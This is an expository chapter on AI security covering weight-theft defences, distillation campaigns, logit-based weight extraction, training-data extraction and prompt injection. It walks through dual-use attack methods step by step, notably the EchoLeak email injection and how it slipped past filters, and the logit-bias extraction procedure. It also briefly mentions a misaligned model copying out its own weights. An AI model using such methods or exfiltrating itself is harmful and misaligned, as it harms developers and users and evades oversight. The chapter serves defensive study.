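Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights during inference. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. The weights arrive encrypted. The processor calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in, a process called attestation. The developer's key server compares the hash with that of the approved version and releases the decryption key only if they match. Someone who controls the server's operating system, including an employee of the cloud company that owns it, should see only encrypted data.

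RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing would be a major improvement, although the technology was not yet ready for production. Companies can now buy AI chips with this protection, but it has gaps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force working out how developers could reach SL5, describes several. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and the checking of code depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the server's main processor. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose weights on the AI chip. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, so the technology may not stop someone who can open the server and attach equipment to it.

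Attestation has the same limit as a signature on a model file. It shows which software is running, but that software may have a bug that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues add that an attacker could extract data by combining permitted operations that are each harmless alone, and that current products have nothing to prevent this.

The task force sees two possible solutions. In a research design called Ascend-CC, the AI chip controls its own memory and checks the sequence of tasks, so it doesn't have to trust the main processor. Alternatively, developers could combine operations into a small set of larger ones, verify that these cannot leak data whatever order they run in, and run only those. This would not need new chips, but it would be harder to program. New hardware features take years to develop, so the task force wants AI companies to talk to chip makers now.

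### Limits on outbound data

The size of a leading model helps the defender. A thief can memorise a password or photograph a page of code, but he has to move the whole weight file, or nearly all of it, to get a working model. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

A connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so copying the file takes:

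1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1.25 gigabytes a second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

If the company caps outbound data at 1 megabyte a second, the same copy takes:

1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte a second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

A transfer of model weights that takes thirteen minutes may finish before anyone has read the alert. If it takes 11.6 days, the security team has a reasonable chance of noticing and stopping it. But a cap on outgoing data only delays the theft, and RAND notes that most state-backed intruders go undetected for years, so the company also has to monitor the data being sent out.

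A cap on outbound data has to apply to all servers combined. If 100 servers can each send 1 megabyte a second, a thief who controls all of them can take a 1-terabyte file of weights in less than three hours. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would halve the time but make the model somewhat worse. The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, published in May 2025, describes how the company caps outbound traffic and can block a transfer when unusual bandwidth suggests that someone is taking weights. The company expected the limits eventually to become low enough to make theft very difficult even for an attacker who had otherwise "significantly compromised" its systems, but did not claim that they were that low yet. Setting the limits also had a side benefit, because the company first had to work out how data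 was leaving its internal systems.

A low cap on outgoing data is difficult for a public service because the service must also send legitimate replies. At about four bytes of text per token, 1 megabyte a second allows about 250,000 tokens of replies a second. That is ample for a research team, but perhaps too little for a service with many millions of users. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously harm legitimate work.

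Any channel that carries a model's replies can also carry stolen weights disguised as replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that outputs came from running the model, which would leave a thief less room to hide data in them. The aim is to make covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours, and so move a system from security level 3 (SL3) to SL4.

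### Attempts to reach SL5

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Two designs published in 2026 suggest it may be more achievable, but both are less convenient than an ordinary AI service.

The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 puts development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay there in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where computers run only code that the company has tested and signed. Physical equipment limits how much data can leave an enclave, so the limit should hold even if an attacker controls all the software. Staff have to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives.

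These rules would be awkward for a company that trains one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange updates constantly. The draft acknowledges that such training may be infeasible under the limit. It also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough to keep out a foreign agency's recruits without government help. The task force's contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but being listed does not mean that they endorse the draft.

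RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) addresses a narrower problem, running a model that has already been trained. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as specified. RAND says companies could build these now with proven technology. This does not really contradict its earlier verdict, which was about internet-connected systems and off-the-shelf products. The new facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response. They are still a proposal, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

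The draft standard also treats a misaligned model that tries to copy its own weights out as a kind of insider. Most defences against spies would also help against such a model. For example, a bandwidth limit works the same way whoever is sending the data. But the standard's first version has no measures designed specifically for this threat.

### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

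Anthropic's security commitments grew out of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that earlier versions required the company to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, including some against weight theft, once a model passed a certain level of capability. Anthropic's 2025 report on one such set, ASL-3, lists two-person authorisation, controls on system changes and on the software that staff machines can run, and limits on outbound data. These measures are meant to stop non-state attackers, so they do not address most of the attacks RAND classes as OC4 and OC5.

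The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the ASL-3 protections still apply to Anthropic's models under the February 2026 version of the policy, and that security must now cover insiders. Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry, where it cites RAND's SL4 and calls for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. However, these recommendations do not commit Anthropic to meeting the same standard by a certain date.

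Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes the goal of preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of the company's models, and its risk reports have an appendix on weight security. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside security specialist's reading of the latest one, notes that offensive hacking led to more of the report's changes, including changes to the weight security appendix, than anything else did, although it is not one of the four threats that the company's policy formally covers.

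Other developers promise different levels of security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that one developer tied its thresholds for dangerous misuse to security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". That would be weak protection for a model capable of serious harm, since SL2 is designed to stop one hacker with $10,000 to spend and does not cover insiders. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

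Outsiders can compare these documents, but the documents do not show whether the defences work. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. That matches Anthropic's stated aims, but it is an estimate not based on an inspection. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish every detail of their security. They could still let an independent team try to steal the weights, then publish how far it got. RAND includes such attempts in SL4, and the results would be better evidence than a list of controls.

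### Known leaks and thefts

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND had counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a leading model leaked permanently: Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

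The two statements are compatible if a leak doesn't count as a theft. Meta was already giving LLaMA to approved researchers when somebody posted it publicly, and Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of a customer with early access. Nobody had to break into the developer's systems in either case. These cases are evidence that a leak of weights can't be undone and that each outside party with a copy adds risk, but they are little evidence of how well a developer's own network would resist a spy.

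Some attackers have breached AI companies but are not known to have taken model weights. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about the company's technology. According to attacksurfaceai, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day the model's limited release began. Anthropic could cut off the group's access to the model, which it could not do if the group had a copy of the weights.

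The lack of confirmed thefts is better evidence that criminals haven't stolen model weights than that states haven't. A criminal would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, as the hackers who took Mistral's source code did, and either would attract attention. An intelligence agency would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

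### How much protection is worth the cost

The case for heavy protection rests mainly on what the next models might do. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company close to automating AI research. A rival state could use a stolen copy of the company's model to build better ones, and the thief would have no public reputation or customers to protect. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5 and warns that AI will also make less well-funded attackers more capable. If he is right, RAND's attacker levels will need revising, because they measure capacity in people and money. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude did most of the tactical work for a few human operators. A group with an OC2 budget may eventually be able to do work that once took ten professionals.

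The most immediate objection to securing weights is that it slows research. Some of RAND's experts thought a company had to limit access to the low tens of people to protect its weights. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Protecting insights is more disruptive, because the company has to restrict conversations, documents and travel as well as files. A developer that accepts these restrictions alone could lose ground to competitors that do not. Restricted interfaces let more people work with a model without being able to copy it, which reduces the conflict between security and research but does not remove it.

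Another objection is that the lead worth protecting may be short. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot had an open-weight model, Kimi K3, which by the company's own account trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beat some closed models on certain tasks (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). If anyone can soon download a model nearly as good as the stolen one, the thief gains only a few months. Algorithmic progress also shortens the lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching today's model in two years would take an eighth of the computing power it takes now.

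This is a strong argument against spending heavily to guard old models. It is weaker for the newest ones, partly because companies do not release every model they have. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that an unreleased model in Anthropic's August report scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Comparisons between public models can therefore understate what a thief would gain.

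Stolen weights would also be more valuable to a rival that is short of chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls* describes leaked remarks in which Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. Stolen weights would let such a company skip the training run, though it would still need chips to run the model.

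Even a few months' lead could matter a great deal if models begin to speed up AI research, but very little otherwise. Nobody knows yet whether they will, and a company that waits to find out may be too late, because secure buildings and chips take years to design. The task force therefore wants developers to start on the slow parts early enough to have SL5 within reach by 2028 or 2029. Each company could then decide whether it needs SL5, and should be able to switch to it within six months.

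## Copying a model or its training data through its interface

Even when a developer keeps its weight files secure, outsiders can extract information about a model by questioning it. With enough answers, they can calculate some of the weights, train another model to imitate the original, or recover parts of the training data. These attacks are specific to AI, although people who carry them out on a large scale also use ordinary fraud, such as fake accounts.

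### Calculating weights from a model's scores

To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It first turns the prompt into a hidden vector *h*, a list of *d* numbers. It then multiplies *h* by a matrix *W*, which has *d* columns and one row for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary:

scores = *W* × *h*

*V* is usually much larger than *d*. The largest of Meta's original LLaMA models has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers, so its 32,000 scores depend on only 8,192 values. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this mismatch to recover weights from commercial models that they could only query.

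A toy model with *V* = 5 and *d* = 2 shows how the attack works. Suppose three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5).

| Token | Row of *W* (secret) | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The attacker sees only the scores. In every row, the third score is twice the first plus the second. A fourth prompt would add another column that is a mixture of the first two, because the model has only two hidden numbers to vary. The number of independent columns, called the rank of the table, therefore stops rising at 2, which is *d*.

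Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker instead calculates the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction. For the toy table they are about 21.9, 2.7 and 0. For a real model, they drop sharply after about the *d*-th value. Carlini and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers, and estimated 2,047.

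The attacker can also recover *W* from the same table, but only up to an unknown *d* × *d* transformation. In this example, the first two columns of scores are *W* multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix of hidden vectors that the attacker does not know. If the developer doubled every number in *W* and halved every hidden vector, the scores would stay the same, so no query could detect the change.

No commercial service returned the full list of scores. However, OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, which are the scores shifted by the same amount. It also let users make chosen tokens more or less likely by adding a bias to their scores. The attacker could add a large bias to four tokens so that they appeared in the top five with the token that was normally most likely. Subtracting the bias gave the four tokens' true scores relative to that token's, and repeating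 this across the vocabulary gave the rest.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that were available on 1 January 2024. They found that *d* was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and extracted all of *W* for $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding *d* cost $200 and $800. They did not extract *W* from these two, but estimated that it would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 figures.

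OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One option was to forbid requests that use both biases and log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities alone does not stop the attack, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses it, and the bias needed reveals the token's score.

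The prices are out of date, and the attack only ever recovered a small part of a model. In the largest original LLaMA, *W* has 32,000 × 8,192 parameters, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the last one, although its width is a clue to the model's size. A competitor who wants a working model can use an easier method that requires none of the original weights.

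### What distillation copies

In distillation, a developer collects a "teacher" model's answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Developers do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they can also do it with a competitor's model. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a 2024 experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

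Distillation copies selected skills, and the model being trained learns only from the kinds of question its developer thought to ask. Reuters notes that distillation does not reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for computing power. A few thousand examples can improve a model that already knows a lot, but they cannot replace its earlier training.

The copy may also lack the teacher's safeguards. A developer who collects answers about programming gets few examples of refusals, and the filters around the original model stay with its owner. A White House memo in April 2026 said that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities and that their makers can strip out security measures, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

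Answers that include their reasoning are the most useful, because the student model can learn the method as well as the result. The teacher model can also grade the student's attempts, and the student's developer can use the grades as rewards in training. Anthropic reported both uses in February 2026.

### The campaigns against American developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

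| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and use of tools by agents |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning, programming, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass censorship |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using network addresses, payment methods and other records. It also said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's attribution, as with its figures for the GTG-1002 campaign, and the company had a commercial and political interest in the findings. In the same post, it argued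 that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee earlier that month, and Google reported an attack on its Gemini model that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The White House said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude. This fits the accusation but is weak evidence, because the web contains many conversations with Claude that any developer might collect. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s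 Kimi K3*, also pointed to a lack of evidence. Moonshot's business head, Huang Zhenxin, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to three techniques the company had developed itself, according to *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網.

In September, Anthropic said that Moonshot had secretly passed nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi's users to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts, shown the users Claude's answers as Kimi's own, and later trained Kimi on those answers (The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, citing Bloomberg).

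The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). These were the three that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that the six had extracted billions of tokens, that distillation was the "critical core" of their development rather than a supplement, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

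The advisory is not entirely reliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and neither American model was out by mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they do not say so.

It is also hard to judge how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. Huang spoke of training on 20 trillion tokens, and even 10 billion distilled tokens would be 0.05% of that. But developers would mostly use distilled answers late in training, when a small amount of good data can make a large difference. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

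A delay at Z.AI is some evidence that distillation matters. The company planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One anonymous source is limited evidence. New restrictions on chips threatened to delay the model further.

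The US government has mostly responded with warnings. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, would be "on the table" when distillation amounted to theft. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the government had not put any company on the list for distillation. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, had not passed by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) argued for it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint investigation by two House committees that also recommended penalizing "illicit extraction".

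### Attack, breach of contract or competition

The US agencies treat the campaigns as a security matter. They published their findings as a cybersecurity advisory and described the methods in the terms they use for intrusions. Their view fits the earlier definition of an attacker, because the developers had not permitted this use. The campaigns also took confidential information, at least where the developer hides the model's reasoning.

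The Straits Times points out that distillation itself is not illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using their models' answers to train competing systems. On this view, a company that breaks the terms has broken a contract, and the developer can close its account or sue. Neither remedy does much to stop a foreign company that buys access through a reseller and can open another account the next day.

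China's commerce ministry regards distillation as normal competition. It called the American claims groundless, accused the US of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Critics elsewhere make a related complaint that American developers trained their own models on other people's work without permission (Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data. That case is not quite parallel, since Moonshot publishes its models for others to use.

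The two governments agree more than their public statements suggest. The White House accepts that distillation has legitimate uses, and Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that they were open to acting against it where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They disagree about whether these campaigns were theft.

Whether copying a model is a security attack depends more on how a company gets the model's answers than on what it does with them. A customer that pays under its own name and trains a competing model on the answers may be breaking a contract, but has not attacked the system. Opening thousands of accounts under false identities is fraud, and the provider's security staff have to deal with it. Tricking a model into revealing reasoning that its developer has encrypted is the clearest example of a security attack, because it defeats a technical control.

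### Recovering the training data

A model's answers can also reveal information about its training data. If the online shop fine-tunes its assistant on past customer conversations, an outsider might try to find out whether a particular conversation was in the data, which is called membership inference. This matters most when membership is itself a secret. For example, anyone who learns that a man's record was used to train a model for an HIV clinic has probably learned that he is a patient there.

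Membership inference works because models usually predict text from their training data better than similar text they have never seen. But some passages are easy for any model to predict, so in stronger attacks the attacker trains many reference models, some with the passage in their data and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

These attacks have been fairly weak against large language models, which are typically trained on each passage only once or a few times, among billions of others. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that most attacks barely did better than guessing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) tested the stronger kind on models with up to a billion parameters. Those attacks did better than chance, but in practical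 settings their AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random passage from the training data above a random passage from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The shop's fine-tuned model is probably more exposed, because each conversation is a larger share of its fine-tuning data and the model may be trained on it several times.

An attacker can also get a model to repeat its training data word for word. The best-known demonstration is *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), in which Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It eventually stopped and produced other text, some of which matched web pages exactly, including people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. ChatGPT's later training had made it rarely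 recite such text in normal use, but had not removed the memorised material.

Newer models still memorise text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, without a jailbreak. With a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. These results are important for copyright but are weaker evidence about private records, because a famous novel appears in many places on the web and a customer's complaint may appear only once.

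### Comparing the defences

No single defence works against all of these attacks.

| Defence | Calculating weights | Distillation | Recovering training data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Slow the attack | Weak against thousands of accounts | Slow the attack | Heavy users have to wait |
| Hidden scores and no biases | Stop the known attack | Little effect | Make membership inference harder | Developers lose useful functions |
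| Account checks | Make attackers easier to trace | Good against fake accounts | Make attackers easier to trace | Less privacy for customers |
| Differential privacy | No effect | No effect | Sets a provable limit | A less accurate model |

Rate limits do little against distillation because attackers can spread the work across many accounts. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many ordinary customers would exceed. Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the signs in the agencies' advisory, such as use around the clock and new subscriptions that reach maximum usage almost immediately. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information about distillation attempts through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, since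 April 2026.

According to Tom's Hardware, some developers buy records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Account checks don't catch this because the provider sees no suspicious customer.

Providers can make the answers less useful instead. The agencies suggest varying the style of replies to suspected distillers, limiting the depth of reasoning, or switching them to a weaker model without telling them. Secrecy makes it harder for the distiller to adapt, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse service without knowing why. Anthropic was more open with Claude Fable 5. When a request was flagged as distillation, Anthropic passed it to a weaker model and told the user, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes.

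Anthropic has also changed its interface to protect Claude's reasoning. The interface returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue the task. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users could get around the encryption by editing the earlier part of the conversation to make Claude decrypt its reasoning and print it. The interface now rejects a request if anything before the reasoning has changed. This check applies to all accounts on the newest models, but on some other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Many honest developers shorten old messages to save money, and they now have to rewrite their software.

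Differential privacy protects the training data and is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ by one record. A randomised training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

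A small ε means that training gives nearly the same range of results with or without the record. The term δ, normally tiny, allows for some chance of exceeding the limit set by ε. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a customer's conversation was in the data. If δ is negligible, access to the model can raise that estimate to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 88% when ε is 2, and 99.97% when ε is 8. A company's claim of differential privacy therefore means very little unless it states ε.

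The usual method limits how far each training example can move the weights, then adds random noise to every adjustment. The noise hides individual records, but it also hides some of what the model should learn, especially about rare cases. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained from scratch with ε of at most 2. Google said it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it does not fully protect a fact that appears in many sequences.

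Few companies would accept that loss in a general model, but differential privacy is more practical for fine-tuning on a small, sensitive collection, because the model has already learned the language from public text. The shop should apply the guarantee to each customer rather than each message, since one customer may have written dozens of messages. It could avoid much of the problem by leaving names, addresses and order numbers out of the training data and letting the assistant look them up in the database once a customer has logged in.

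## Prompt injection and other hostile inputs

Attackers can also use a model's inputs to make it give a wrong answer or take a harmful action. Some do not need an account, because they can leave hostile text where the model will read it.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Take an image *x* with the correct label *y*. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change *d* that makes the loss as large as possible without exceeding a size limit *e*:

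maximise *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*), subject to ‖*d*‖ ≤ *e*

The size ‖*d*‖ is often the largest change to any single pixel, and the attacker sets *e* low enough that people won't notice the difference.

A very simple classifier shows why a tiny change can be enough. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, adds up the results and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. A photograph of a stop sign scores 3. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, so he darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the rest. Together the changes lower the score by:

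10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5

The score falls from 3 to −2, and the classifier no longer detects a stop sign. Random noise that changed every pixel by the same amount would typically move the score by about 0.05, because most of the effects would cancel out.

In a real neural network, the attacker can use the gradient, which developers also use to adjust the weights in training, to calculate which way to change each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy did this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) with a photograph that a network had labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change too small to see, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A malware author can attack a malware detector in a similar way, as long as the altered program still runs.

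Researchers have regularly used variants of known attacks to break published defences against adversarial examples, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recount in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Training a model on altered images gives meaningful protection only if developers keep searching for the most damaging alterations during training, and even then only against the kinds of alteration they searched for.

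Text is harder to attack by calculation because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. One well-known method makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) to find a hostile string of 20 tokens. But an attacker who can send text to a language model has the easier option of writing an instruction.

### Instructions and data in one stream

When a customer asks the online shop's assistant about an order, the shop's software joins the system prompt, the question and any relevant documents into one sequence of tokens. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give priority to the system prompt. This training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the other parts, but nothing in the model prevents it from doing so.

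In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the hostile instruction into the conversation, for example to make the assistant reveal its system prompt. Many jailbreaks also work this way. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in their CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

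Indirect injection is the greater danger for agents because the attacker acts with the user's permissions, and one hostile web page can affect every agent that reads it.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack worked:

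1. The attacker emailed an employee. The text looked like a business request to a person, so it got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material and put the email into its prompt along with internal documents.
3. Copilot followed the email's instructions. It added an image to its answer, with confidential details from the documents written into the image's web address.
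4. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically, which sent the address and the data in it to the attacker's server.

The employee did not have to click anything. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Two other safeguards should have stopped the data from leaving. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from permitted sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that could fetch an image for the attacker.

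Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, in June. It knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection took data out of a production AI system, but this is debatable because the ChatGPT plugin attack of 2023 did something similar.

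The AI-specific flaw in EchoLeak was that Copilot followed instructions in an email. The missed link format and the overly trusted Microsoft service were ordinary web security flaws that engineers know how to fix. Microsoft's later changes include removing such links and images from incoming content. This closes one route for leaking data, but it does not make the model better at ignoring instructions in hostile emails.

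A related attack called ShadowLeak worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. OpenAI's servers sent the stolen data, so the user's computer and company network might have had no record of the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there was no evidence of victims.

### Attacks reported in 2026

OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports a 2026 case in which prompt injections through public forms led to data leaks involving Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, which companies use to build their own agents. It says Microsoft and Salesforce both issued patches. OECD classed the case as an incident because the flaws had been "exploited in practice". The summary is good evidence that the flaws were real, but weaker evidence that criminals used them, because it is AI-generated and its description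 would also fit a demonstration by researchers.

There are other signs that attackers have started to use the technique. In late April 2026, researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint reported indirect prompt injections against working AI systems, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026). By August, criminals were developing tools to inject instructions into agents (Underhill, 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*).

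Attackers also put instructions in the add-ons that people install for their agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes a study by Ox Security, which sells security products, of 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. These included MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools, and "skills", which are sets of instructions for particular tasks. Ox found prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious and 26% of the flagged skills. These percentages do not show how common the problem is among all add-ons. None of the flagged skills ran malicious code on installation, so a scanner that looks only for such code would have missed them.

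### Why the NCSC expects no complete fix

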